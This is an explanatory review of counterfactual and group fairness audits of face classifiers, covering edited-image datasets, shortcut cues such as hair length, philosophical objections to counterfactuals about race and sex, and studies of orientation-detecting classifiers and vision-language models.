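The datasets CelebA-CF and LFW-CF pair photographs with copies in which InstructPix2Pix changed the person's apparent sex. The process started with 720 photographs from CelebA and 632 from LFW, with equal numbers for each combination of sex and label. Five annotators judged every pair using a list of features related to sex, such as facial hair, the Adam's apple, the jawline and the hairline, and checked whether the rest of the face had stayed the same. The datasets include only the 230 CelebA pairs and 144 LFW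 pairs that at least three annotators approved.

Five other annotators checked the remaining pairs. By majority vote, they found that the sex-related features had changed correctly in 96.5 percent of the CelebA pairs and 98.6 percent of the LFW pairs. Blond hair, grey hair and smiling had stayed the same in an average of 96.0 percent of the CelebA pairs and 93.8 percent of the LFW pairs. They did not check hair length, which Jung and colleagues later used to explain their results.

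### Fewer changed predictions, but no smaller gap

Jung and colleagues calculated the flip rate on the edited pairs and the equalized-odds gap on the original test photographs. The gap here is the larger of two differences between women and men, one in true-positive rate and the other in false-positive rate.

They compared an ordinary classifier with two that they had trained on edited faces as well. For one, they simply added the edited images to the training data. For the other, they used counterfactual pairing, which penalises the network whenever its outputs for the two images in a pair differ. The figures are averages over four training runs:

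| Training | CelebA accuracy | CelebA flip rate | CelebA gap (points) | LFW flip rate | LFW gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.53% | 10.26% | 47.10 | 18.06% | 7.66 |
| Edited images added | 95.41% | 4.65% | 44.71 | 12.15% | 7.86 |
| Counterfactual pairing | 94.10% | 2.53% | 51.01 | 9.20% | 8.74 |

With counterfactual pairing, predictions changed in about 6 of the 230 CelebA pairs, down from about 24. The editor had also altered the hair colour or the smile in a few percent of pairs, so these mistakes alone might explain most of the remaining six.

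The equalized-odds gap, however, rose from 47.10 to 51.01 points. The rise could be chance, because the gap's standard deviation across runs of ordinary training was 5.6 points. But the results give no sign that the gap fell, and the LFW results follow the same pattern.

A gap this large on CelebA almost certainly comes from errors on blond men. Most blond people in the dataset are women, so a classifier can misclassify half of the blond men and still classify more than 95 percent of all photographs correctly.

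### What the edit leaves alone

Jung and colleagues explain the result with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Hair colour, sex-related features and hair length each have an arrow to the part of the picture where they are visible, and those parts together make up the photograph. Sex-related features and hair length are correlated, but no arrow runs from the first to the second, because a beard doesn't cause short hair. The correlation must have another cause, such as customs about how women and men wear their hair.

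An edit that changes only the sex-related features and their effects therefore leaves hair length unchanged. Counterfactual pairing trains the network to ignore whatever differs between the two images, so the network can still use hair length.

A retrained classifier could recognise blond hair only when it is long, whatever the face looks like. Editing the jawline or adding a beard would never change its answer, so its flip rate would be zero. But if 90 percent of blond women and 30 percent of blond men have long hair, it would recognise blond hair in those same percentages of women and men, a gap of 60 percentage points.

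### The theorem

Jung and colleagues proved a limit on how large this gap can be. Let $A$ stand for the sex-related features, $Y$ for the true label and $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction. Let $x_Y$ be the part of the picture that shows the label (here, the colour of the hair) and $x_G$ the part that shows hair length. If edits to $A$ never change the classifier's predictions, then

$$\bigl|P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid A=0, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid A=1, Y=y)\bigr| \le \sum_{x_Y} P(x_Y \mid Y=y)\,\max_{x_G,\,x_G'} d(x_G, x_G')$$

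where

$$d(x_G, x_G') = \bigl|P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid x_Y, x_G) - P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid x_Y, x_G')\bigr|$$

The left-hand side is the gap between groups among people with the same true label, for example the difference between the shares of blond women and blond men whom the classifier labels "blond". On the right, $d$ is how much the chance of that prediction changes when hair length goes from $x_G$ to $x_G'$ and hair colour stays the same. The maximum uses the two hair lengths that make the most difference. The sum averages this over all shades of hair, weighting each shade by how common it is among people with that label.

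Since the sex-related features don't affect the prediction, only hair colour and hair length can. The proof assumes that blond women and blond men have the same mix of shades, so any gap between their average predictions must come from their different mixes of hair length. That gap can't be larger than the largest effect hair length has on a prediction.

The theorem gives only an upper bound on the gap. In the invented example, $d$ is 1 because hair length completely decides the answer, so the bound is 100 points, but the actual gap is 60. If blond women and blond men wore their hair equally long, the gap would be zero and the bound would still be 100. A classifier that is sensitive to hair length can therefore have a large gap or none. The theorem is useful because it guarantees that a classifier that ignores both the sex-related features and hair length can't have a large gap.

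That guarantee depends on assumptions that may not hold in CelebA. If the blond men have darker hair than the blond women, or annotators applied the label differently to them, a gap can arise from hair colour alone. The diagram also includes only one extra attribute, whereas real photographs have many. Jung and colleagues further assume that no causal path links the sex-related features to the label, which is hard to reconcile with most blond people in CelebA being women.

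### Changing the hair

Jung and colleagues tested whether their classifiers used hair length by editing 160 CelebA photographs, 40 for each combination of sex and hair colour. They painted over part of each photograph by hand, using the hair colour to add hair and the background colour to remove it. A diffusion model then turned the strokes into realistic hair or background and left the rest of the photograph unchanged.

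Altering hair length changed 15.27 percent of the ordinary classifier's predictions and 20.37 percent of the predictions from the classifier trained with counterfactual pairing. The difference is about eight photographs, which is weak evidence by itself.

A second experiment further supports the explanation. Jung and colleagues added two kinds of visual noise to small pictures of animals and vehicles, the first standing in for sex-related features and the second for hair length, so they could control the correlation between them. When the correlation was strong, changing the second kind of noise flipped 21 percent of predictions from the ordinary classifier and 41 percent from the one trained with pairing. As the correlation increased, pairing fell further short of equalized odds.

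Hair length was also an intuitive choice, and other attributes might matter as much. From the internal features of the classifier trained with pairing, Jung and colleagues could predict hair length with 65 percent accuracy, a fringe with 68 percent and a hat with 73 percent. All three attributes correlate strongly with sex in CelebA-CF.

### Why another cue can take over

Jung and colleagues think that sex-related features and hair length are both shortcuts, cues that help predict the label in the training pictures but aren't part of it. A network that can no longer use one shortcut relies more on the other. Khani and Liang (2020) had already described this risk in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, which includes experiments on CelebA.

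Hair length can also start to change more predictions without gaining weight in the network. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses simple linear models in which a classifier adds up the evidence from the real feature and from each shortcut. In these models, training on edits that scramble one shortcut removes its contribution without changing the relative weights of the others.

Say that blond hair adds 2 to the total, that feminine features add 3 and masculine ones subtract 3, and that long hair adds 4 and short hair subtracts 4. The classifier answers "blond" when the total is positive:

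| Blond person | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, long hair | 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Woman, short hair | 2 + 3 − 4 = 1 | 2 − 4 = −2 |
| Man, long hair | 2 − 3 + 4 = 3 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Man, short hair | 2 − 3 − 4 = −5 | 2 − 4 = −2 |

Before retraining, changing hair length flips the classifier's answer only for men. Afterwards it flips the answer for everyone, although hair length's effect on the score is still 4. If 90 percent of the blond women and 30 percent of the blond men have long hair, the gap shrinks from 70 percentage points to 60, but only because the classifier now misses the short-haired women, while finding no more of the men than before.

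Alavi observed similar losses with pictures of birds on land or water backgrounds, some of them watermarked. Training a network to ignore the background raised accuracy in the worst-off group from 66.5 to 93.4 percent, but lowered it from 97.3 to 93.5 percent for birds with a misleading watermark on an ordinary background. Training it to ignore both shortcuts raised the worst-off group's accuracy to 98.2 percent. In the linear models, removing a shortcut can fail to help the worst-off group but can't hurt it. This would fit the CelebA result if the rise from 47 to 51 points was due to chance.

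A flip test can miss shortcuts that a classifier uses. Alavi added eight shortcuts, such as a colour tint or a border, to pictures of cats and dogs. Changing one of them rarely flipped a prediction, because the other seven outweighed it. In three of five training runs, a test based on flip rates found none of the eight, while a test based on changes in the logit found them all. A face classifier could likewise pass a flip test for sex-related features because hair, makeup and clothes all support the same prediction.

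### Lowering both gaps

Jung and colleagues' own remedy is counterfactual knowledge distillation, in which a new network, the student, learns to imitate an ordinary classifier, the teacher. If $\mathbf{h}^T(x)$ is the teacher's internal description of an image $x$ and $x'$ is the edited version, the student's target for both images is the average

$$\mathbf{t} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\mathbf{h}^T(x) + \mathbf{h}^T(x')\bigr]$$

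Training penalises the squared distance between this target and the student's description of each image. Because the two images share one target, the student learns to treat them alike, as with counterfactual pairing. But it also learns to respond to images as the teacher does, and the ordinary teacher is less sensitive to hair length than a classifier trained with pairing. The full method adds the pairing penalty.

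On CelebA, this cut the flip rate from 10.26 to 4.44 percent and the equalized-odds gap from 47.10 to 13.23 points. Changing hair length now flipped 10.85 percent of predictions. The gap depended on the teacher and was 34.49 points when the teacher was itself a classifier trained with pairing.

Accuracy fell from 95.53 to 93.08 percent, so errors rose by more than half. Without the pairing penalty, the method kept most of the benefit and lost less accuracy, with 94.12 percent accuracy, a flip rate of 4.31 percent and a gap of 14.11 points. The penalty was more useful on LFW, where it reduced the flip rate from 12.42 to 7.94 percent, and the full method reduced the gap to 1.88 points. However, a smaller gap could mean that the classifier recognises more blond men, fewer blond women, or both.

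The training edits were also unfiltered, and annotators had rejected about two thirds of the edits made for CelebA-CF. Using the pictures with added noise, Jung and colleagues tested how much faulty edits matter. When 60 percent of the edits were faulty, the gap after distillation was 14.9 points, compared with 7.3 for correct edits and 27.5 for ordinary training. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) reports a related problem with chest X-rays, where an editing method that ignored the causal relations between variables also changed unrelated parts of the image. Adding that method's pictures to the training data reduced the accuracy gap between age groups less than the other methods did.

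### Why tables gave a different answer

Jung and colleagues contrast their finding with earlier studies of tabular data, in which counterfactual fairness did imply group fairness. In the main one, *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) proved that counterfactual fairness can be equivalent to a group fairness measure, but which measure depends on how bias got into the data.

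If race affects only the record of offending and not the offending itself, as when police are more likely to report and prosecute offenders of a certain race, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity (equal rates of positive predictions). If inclusion in the data depends on people's group and outcome, as when poorer patients are less likely to get a laboratory test, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equalized odds. If inclusion depends on their group and the features used for prediction, as with a bank's customers, it is equivalent to calibration, which here means that a given prediction is right equally often in each group.

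Anthis and Veitch checked this on census records to which they had added an invented protected attribute and each kind of bias. These are the differences between the groups for predictors built to be counterfactually fair:

| Source of bias | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased record of the outcome | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection by outcome | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
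| Selection by predictors | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

Only the matching measure is close to zero in each row. So even with tabular data, a counterfactually fair predictor can fail most group measures, and an auditor who picks one that doesn't match will find a gap.

The proof also requires that nothing influences both the protected attribute and the other features. This is plausible for a table where "sex" records a fact from birth. The condition fails in Jung and colleagues' diagram because "sex" there means a set of visible features, which can share causes with hair length.

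Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the attribute. Kusner and colleagues' broader definition also covers the effects of a person's sex, which could include hair length. A classifier that relies on hair length might therefore pass Jung and colleagues' test and still be unfair by Kusner and colleagues' definition.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) went further than Anthis and Veitch, arguing that *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*. Silva (2024), who helped write the original definition, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. His counterexample is a predictor that scores each person by how far they are above or below their own group's average. Both groups get the same spread of predictions, so demographic parity holds. But a woman who is well above the average for women might have been nearer the average for men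 had she been a man. Her prediction would then have been different, which violates counterfactual fairness. No data can settle whether this is so, because nobody is observed as both a woman and a man.

### Equal rates, unstable predictions

Silva's example shows the converse problem, in which the groups' rates match but individual predictions would change if the attribute did. Jung and colleagues also found this in practice. One method they tested on LFW trains a network to represent both sexes in statistically similar ways. It cut the equalized-odds gap from 7.66 to 2.15 points, but changing a person's sex-related features with the editor still changed 16.07 percent of predictions, down from 18.06 percent.

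Attribute tests and group comparisons can also agree. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), information linked to sex raised the favoured sex's scores by 7.5 points on average and lowered the other's by 8.0 points, in line with a 17-point gap in favourable decisions. But that model had a large gap between groups. A classifier can also fail an attribute test when a group comparison finds little difference.

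In *The Matrix Reloaded*, Pinto, Carreiro and colleagues (2024) audited a model that predicts complications after heart surgery. The model detected 71.4 percent of complications among smokers and 74.6 percent among non-smokers. Among patients without complications, it correctly classified 52.8 percent of smokers and 49.0 percent of non-smokers. The two groups differed by less than four points on each rate.

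Pinto and colleagues then altered the smokers' records to resemble those of non-smokers, moving each related measurement to the equivalent position among non-smokers. The model now predicted complications for 54.5 percent of the smokers it had correctly predicted would have none. This is odd, since smoking makes complications more likely. Smoking wasn't one of the model's inputs, so the change came through features correlated with it.

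The 54.5 percent figure is not very reliable because it depends heavily on a correction for gender. In these records, 88 percent of the smokers were men, so turning smokers into non-smokers also tended to make them look more like women. Without the correction, the figure was 22.8 percent.

The right audit depends on the complaint. A woman who believes that a program would have treated her differently if her face had looked more masculine needs a paired-image test on her own photograph. Similar error rates for women and men don't rule this out, because opposite changes can cancel across a group. If blond men complain that the program misses them more often than blond women, they need an observational audit, and a flip rate near zero doesn't disprove their complaint. A short-haired woman who suspects that her hair length affected her result needs a third test that varies hair length, because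 she could be right even if the program passes the other two.

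## Objections to the questions these audits ask

A paired-image test is meant to answer the question of how a classifier would have treated someone if their sex or race were different and everything else about them were the same. Several legal scholars and philosophers doubt that this question has a clear meaning. Better editing software makes the two pictures match more closely, but it doesn't answer that objection. Another objection applies to classifiers built to detect personality, sexual orientation or criminality. If a face doesn't reveal the trait, the classifier doesn't work, even if it makes as many mistakes about women as about men.

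### Can race or sex change on its own?

In a 1984 television sketch, Eddie Murphy puts on white makeup and goes around New York as "Mr. White". A shop gives him a free newspaper, and a bank lends him $50,000 even though he has no ID. This looks like a perfect paired test because the same man appears once as Black and once as white. Researchers run similar tests by sending matched actors, or identical written applications, to employers.

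*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) disputes the usual view that such tests isolate the effect of race. That view assumes an experimenter can add race to a person, like freckles, and leave the rest unchanged. Kohler-Hausmann takes the constructivist view that slavery, segregation and other institutions created racial categories and gave them their meaning. On this view, skin colour signals the category and so changes how people interpret everything else about a person. For example, an employer may read the same high-school diploma differently on a Black applicant's résumé because segregation and neglect left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools.

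Her example for sex is a man and a woman who apply for a job in identical skirts. The clothes match, but only the man is breaking a convention. Whether rejecting him is discriminatory depends on what employers may fairly expect people to wear, and matching the applicants more closely cannot settle that. The same problem arises with photographs. Joo and Kärkkäinen feminised a man's face and kept his haircut, but short hair has a different social meaning on a woman.

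Kohler-Hausmann still thinks paired tests can provide good evidence of discrimination, because most people agree that applicants with the same qualifications deserve equal treatment whatever their race. In her view, a difference in outcomes is evidence of discrimination only when combined with that moral judgement and some knowledge of history.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*, direct the argument at causal diagrams. These diagrams assume modularity, which means that one cause-and-effect relation can be changed without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are constitutive, meaning that they are part of what sex is as a social category. Similarly, they argue, believing in the resurrection of Christ is part of what Catholicism is, rather than a cause or an effect of being Catholic. An individual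 Catholic can skip Mass and still be Catholic, but if all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a synagogue, "Catholic" would mean something different.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female ones. Within departments the gap disappeared, because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. In a standard causal analysis, researchers hold the department fixed and call any remaining gap the direct effect of sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society. If equal numbers of women and men applied to study mathematics, sex would mean something else, so it is unclear what we can learn from such a world about fairness in this one.

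They also ask why anyone cares about discrimination by sex in particular. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be irrational and unkind, but this would lack the special wrong of sex discrimination because earlobes have no bearing on anyone's schooling, career or standing. An analysis that reduces sex to a bodily trait therefore leaves out what makes the treatment discriminatory.

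Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) also urged caution about counterfactuals that involve social categories. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) explains that before supposing someone belonged to a different category, we have to specify what the categories are and what a different version of that person would be like. Kusner and colleagues' counterfactual fairness partly meets this requirement, since it lets a change of group alter its consequences instead of holding everything else fixed. But it still represents the group and its consequences as separate items in a diagram, and the constructivists deny that the two can be separated.

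The objection weakens results that an auditor reports as "the effect of race" or "the effect of sex" much more than it weakens a statement such as "a heavier jaw lowers the score by 0.04". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a researcher can vary one feature of one individual, but they dispute that doing so supports a general claim about the category.

### Changing only visible features

One reply is to make only narrower claims. Denton and colleagues edited beards and makeup in their smile-detector audit but left the "male" label alone. The label treats gender as binary and as obvious from a face, and they thought that using it would harm people who don't fit either category. The celebrities in CelebA also show a narrow range of gender expression, so editing the label would have changed several conventional signs of gender at once, such as facial hair and makeup. Even with careful explanation,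 the edited pictures could suggest that women and men do and should look a certain way. Denton and colleagues advise other researchers to avoid editing "unstable social constructs like gender" and to change only characteristics that people can observe.

Auditors of a smile detector answered the constructivist criticism by arguing that a beard may be strongly correlated with a group but neither constitutes the group nor follows from belonging to it. Kohler-Hausmann's skirt example suggests that this answer is too quick, since conventions about appearance may be part of what sex means socially. Whoever is right, the audit can still measure whether adding a beard makes the detector miss smiles.

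Auditors still rely on social groups when they choose which attributes to test. Beards, unlike wall colour, seem relevant to fairness because they are associated with men. Denton and colleagues also used the "male" label to balance the photographs from which they learned their edits, and to report error rates separately for women and men. Reporting those rates is in tension with their warning that reporting results by a gender binary implicitly condones the binary, but without them nobody would have known that the detector missed men's smiles more often than women's.

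Refusing to edit gender also limits what an audit can show. A woman who suspects that a more masculine face would have got her a better result can't find out from separate tests of beards and makeup, particularly if several features matter only in combination.

### Changing what observers perceive

The statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed a different reply in 2011. Nobody can change an applicant's race, but an experimenter can change the race that an employer perceives. The employer becomes the subject of the experiment, and the effect is

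$$E\bigl[Y(b, x) - Y(w, x)\bigr]$$

where $Y$ is the decision, $b$ and $w$ mean that the employer perceives the applicant as Black or white, and $x$ stands for all the applicant's other features. This suits image audits, in which researchers can ask people what they see in an edited face. Balakrishnan and colleagues labelled their synthetic faces in this way.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, answer that people don't perceive race first and the other features separately. They cite experiments in which people were more likely to see a shove as violent when the person shoving was Black, and more likely to classify someone in high-status clothes as white. They therefore rewrite the effect as

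$$E\bigl[Y(b\,b_x) - Y(w\,w_x)\bigr]$$

Here $b_x$ is the feature $x$ as it appears in someone perceived as Black. The notation omits the comma to show that the employer responds to a whole person.

Suppose a prosecutor reads two files that differ only in the suspect's race, and both arrests took place in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor may find the location surprising for the white suspect and unremarkable for the Black one, so matching the files on location can make them differ in another respect. A researcher therefore has to decide which similarities entitle people to equal treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann regard this as a moral decision and want researchers to defend it openly.

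Part of this argument loses force when the decision-maker is an image classifier. A prosecutor brings a lifetime of expectations to a file, whereas the classifier receives only pixels, and an auditor can make the pixels of the hair identical in two pictures. If the effect of short hair depends on the face, the auditor can measure the difference by scoring four versions of the picture, one for each combination of two hairstyles and two faces. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann dislike describing this as an interaction between two features, which they compare to explaining the word "effect" as an "e" interacting with "ffect". The description seems fair for pixels, because the auditor can swap the hair and the face separately.

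The four scores still leave open the moral question of whether a man with short hair should be compared with a woman who has the same haircut or with one whose haircut is common among women. And people's expectations can still reach the classifier through its training labels, since the annotators saw whole people too.

### Changing a signal

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends paired tests more directly. His model case is an experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers similar résumés under stereotypically Black or white names. The names affected callback rates. Each name was a signal from which the employer could infer race. Changing it didn't change anyone's race, and the purpose wasn't to study names.

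Let $C$ be the category, $S$ the signal and $Y$ the outcome. In an ordinary experiment, the researcher sets $S$ without regard to $C$, whereas in a signal manipulation, the researcher sets $S$ to the value it would have had if $C$ had been different. The employer then reacts as if to an applicant from the other group. This works only if the signal is reliable and the employer recognises it. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked the names they used against birth records and a survey, and dropped Maurice and Jerome because respondents didn't recognise them as typically Black.

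Weinberger also uses one of Kohler-Hausmann's own examples to argue against her. Kohler-Hausmann imagines a society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement for them. An anthropologist who studied only the effects of capes would miss the social order behind them. Weinberger agrees, but points out that lending a cape and stick to a commoner is still a good way to test whether pedestrians treat Royals differently. A category can be socially constructed and still be separate from its signs, in the same way that society decides how much a painting's authenticity is worth, but the authenticity is separate from the label.

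Weinberger admits that the method fails when there are too many signals. After the first presidential debate of 2016, researchers restaged it with an actress as Donald Trump and an actor as Hillary Clinton, each copying the original words and gestures. Many spectators liked the male Clinton less than they had liked the real one, and some wondered why he smiled so much. Clinton's sex may still have made a difference, because people may judge a man's smile differently. One could make the male Clinton smile less, but then his jokes, clothes and gestures might need adjusting too. Weinberger thinks that if the list of adjustments never ends, the question of what her sex caused no longer has a clear answer.

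A photograph can signal a person's sex in more ways than a résumé but fewer than a debate. The classifier has only the picture, but the face, hair, makeup and clothes can all indicate sex. Weinberger's account doesn't specify which of them to change. He discusses a similar problem in the case of a man fired for being married to a man. A woman married to a man would have kept the job, which suggests sex discrimination, but a woman married to a woman would also have lost it, which suggests that sex wasn't the reason. The choice of comparison depends on what we think laws against sex discrimination are for.

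An auditor can at least avoid hiding the choice of which features to change by running the test twice, once changing only the face and once changing the hair and makeup as well. If the scores change only in the second test, a report that says only "no effect of sex" would be misleading.

Giving up on such tests would also create a problem for discrimination law. Weinberger notes that employers may legally reject someone out of personal dislike, so a law against racial discrimination has to distinguish that from rejection because of race. If nobody can separate a person's race from everything else about them, even in a simple case, the law can't make that distinction. This seems a strong reason to keep using paired tests where the signals are few and well understood. It doesn't help with harder problems, such as separating the effects of race from those of class, which Weinberger says historians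 and sociologists may be better placed to study.

The argument continues in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), which discusses the requirement that a person's race "and only their race" be different. Hu's *Discrimination, Causation, and Detecting Normative Phenomena* also examines what she calls the "very popular" practice of equating the causal effects of race with discrimination.

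### Reading sexual orientation from photographs

A perfect smile detector could still be a poor detector of happiness, because many unhappy people smile for a camera. Denton and colleagues, who chose smile detection because they saw a range of beneficial uses for it and few harmful ones, were careful to distinguish smiling from happiness. They wrote that inferring an emotion from an expression would require evidence that the inference is reliable, specific, generalizable and valid.

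The best-known dispute about a trait that isn't plainly visible began when Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported in 2018 that neural networks were more accurate than people at detecting sexual orientation from facial images. In response, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell (who also worked on the smile-detector audit) surveyed people about habits such as wearing makeup or glasses and having facial hair. They used the answers to show how much of the networks' success could come from grooming and the way people photograph themselves.

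A little arithmetic shows why this explanation is plausible. Suppose 60 percent of straight women and 40 percent of gay women wear eye makeup in their photographs. Someone who sees one photograph from each group has to say which woman is gay. If only one of them wears eye makeup, the guess is the other woman, and otherwise it is a coin toss. With $p$ and $q$ for the two shares, the chance of being right is

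$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p - q}{2} = 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6$$

Three independent habits with the same 20-point difference would raise this to about 68 percent, without any information about face shape. Photo habits can raise it further. For example, research on profile pictures suggests that gay people tend to choose more vibrant backgrounds.

The survey couldn't show which cues the networks actually used. An attribute test could help by adding glasses or removing makeup and recording how much the score for "gay" changes. But any signal left after the auditor had ruled out every listed habit still might not be biological, because camera angle, expression and lighting are also partly a matter of choice. A network that works on one kind of profile picture may therefore fail on passport photographs, or on profile pictures from a country with different fashions.

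### Interview software and bookshelves

In 2021 the German public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested software that assesses job applicants' personalities from video interviews. Glasses, a headscarf or a bookshelf in the background changed the personality scores.

This paired test provides evidence about validity even though nobody knew the applicant's true scores. Putting on glasses doesn't make a person more conscientious, so if two videos of the same person differ only in the glasses and get different scores, at least one score is wrong as a measure of personality.

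A defender of the software could say that bookshelves are evidence about character, though weak, since people who like ideas may own more books. Even if they do, the software would be scoring the room. An applicant can hire a better background, and someone who shares a small flat may not have one to show. A change in score for wearing a headscarf is more troubling, because it could put women at a disadvantage for practising their religion.

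Passing BR's test would not have shown that the software's personality scores were valid, however, because software that gave everyone the same score would also pass. Paired tests can only show that a measure is invalid.

### Models that refuse to guess but redraw the face

Developers have since trained some models to refuse questions about sexual orientation. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked two vision-language models, one from Google's Gemini family and one from OpenAI, whether the person in a picture was gay or straight. Both consistently refused to answer across 150 images. When asked which of two people was more likely to be gay, they refused more than 90 percent of the time.

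But the same models usually complied when Datta and colleagues asked them to make a person "look" gay or straight. The researchers requested eight versions of each of 1,002 AI-generated faces, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic identities and two orientations. With up to five attempts per request, Gemini refused 5 of the 8,016 requests and OpenAI's model refused 24 percent. OpenAI's model was more likely to refuse when the request contained the word "gay".

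In a pilot study, the models sometimes added a rainbow pin or a romantic partner, so the final instructions ruled out symbols and extra people. Datta and colleagues then trained separate classifiers to distinguish the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones. The classifiers were right 83 to 88 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Cropping the pictures to the face made little difference. The models had also changed people's expressions, but the classifiers were still right 72 percent of the time when the researchers kept only the more neutral faces.

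The people in these pictures don't exist, so they have no sexual orientation. A classifier can evidently score well at telling "gay" faces from "straight" ones when the only thing to learn is a stereotype. High accuracy alone therefore can't establish what a classifier has learned, but this result doesn't show what Wang and Kosinski's networks learned from real photographs.

Datta and colleagues also used integrated gradients to find which parts of the face mattered. Hair received about 49 percent of the total attribution in faces that looked female and about 25 percent in those that looked male. They connect this with the stereotype that lesbians have short hair. Long hair also fills more of the picture, which may explain part of the difference.

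The stereotypes also appeared in text. When the models wrote short character sketches of the people in the edited pictures, without being told about the edits, they mentioned jobs in fashion and theatre more often for the "gay" versions and contact sports such as soccer more often for the "straight" ones.

A similar experiment with criminal records shows how easily a classifier can succeed for a trivial reason. The classifier initially told OpenAI's "criminal" faces from its "innocent" ones with 97 percent accuracy, but the researchers then found mugshot backgrounds and police placards in the pictures. After they told the image model to leave these out, accuracy was 86 percent, though that figure is imprecise because it comes from only three training runs. For Qwen, a model with openly available weights, accuracy was only 54 to 61 percent on criminality but 84 to 90 percent on orientation,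 so image models don't all draw the same stereotypes.

Most of these experiments date from December 2025 and January 2026. Informal checks as late as August 2026 gave similar results, but newer versions may behave differently. The results give auditors reason to be wary of asking an image editor for a social category. A request to make someone "look gay" produces whatever the editor associates with being gay, so the resulting pair of images tests how a classifier responds to that stereotype.

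### Why equal scores don't make a classifier valid

A company might respond to such criticism by making its classifier equally accurate for every group. To see why this isn't enough, imagine hiring software that ignores the video and selects 30 percent of applicants by lottery:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 200 | 500 |
| Unsuitable applicants | 800 | 500 |
| Suitable and selected | 60 | 150 |
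| Unsuitable and selected | 240 | 150 |
| True-positive rate | 30% | 30% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 30% |

The lottery selects the same share of each group and satisfies equalized odds. It also passes every attribute test, because editing the video can't change the result. But being selected doesn't make a person any more likely to be able to do the job. Of those selected from group A, 20 percent are suitable, and of those selected from group B, 50 percent are, the same percentages as among all applicants from each group.

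Real software is harder to judge because nobody knows the true values of traits such as trustworthiness. Developers often use other people's impressions as labels, and a classifier that copies the raters' prejudices perfectly still satisfies equalized odds. Testing validity takes separate evidence, such as whether the scores predict how new employees behave at work, and whether a person's scores stay the same when they are filmed on another day in another room.

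Equal error rates across groups can also hide how often a positive result is wrong. Suppose that in every group, 50 people in 1,000 have some trait, and a classifier detects 80 percent of them but also flags 20 percent of everyone else. For every 1,000 people in each group, it flags 40 correctly and 190 wrongly, so only 17 percent of those it flags have the trait.

For some traits, a more accurate classifier would do more harm. Datta and colleagues note that 66 countries criminalise same-sex sexual activity and that six of them can punish it with death. In those countries, a classifier that could identify gay people, equally well in every racial group, would be more dangerous than one that guessed. Denton and colleagues warn that some facial analysis tasks can reinforce injustice even when the classifier performs equally well across groups.

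## Testing vision-language models and image-ranking models

A smile detector has a fixed list of labels and always gives the same picture the same score. Newer systems often have no such list. People can ask a vision-language model almost anything about a photograph, and image-ranking models rate how good a picture is. Auditors can still compare groups or edit one attribute of an image, but they first have to decide what to use as the score.

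### What replaces the classifier score

CLIP turns a picture and a phrase into two lists of numbers, $\mathbf{i}$ and $\mathbf{t}$. Its training pushes the lists for matching pictures and phrases to point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between them measures how well they match:

$$\cos(\mathbf{i}, \mathbf{t}) = \frac{\mathbf{i}\cdot\mathbf{t}}{\|\mathbf{i}\|\,\|\mathbf{t}\|}$$

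The similarity score between an image and a phrase is useful only in comparison with other such scores, because it isn't a probability and varies little. In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) compared synthetic faces with phrases about positive traits. The average similarity was 0.232 for Black faces, 0.236 for white faces and 0.241 for Asian faces.

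A vision-language model that answers in words writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It first gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a logit $z_v$, from which an auditor can calculate the probability of "Yes":

$$P(\text{Yes}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

A low probability for "Yes" can mean that the model is more likely to answer "No", or that it would start its answer with another word. If a company doesn't reveal these probabilities, the auditor can ask the model the same question about many pictures and count the answers.

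Image-ranking models, also called reward models, return a preference score. PickScore, ImageReward and HPS were trained on people's choices and ratings of generated images. *Bias at the End of the Score* describes how developers use such scores to filter training images, choose the best of several generated images and fine-tune image generators.

### Wording, answer order and refusals

*Ask Me Again Differently* (Malik, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) asked five small open models whether the people in 5,010 photographs had each of 100 traits, such as "loyal" or "vulgar". It worded each question in five ways, including "Is the person in the image loyal?" and "Does the person look loyal?" The probability of "Yes" differed significantly between wordings.

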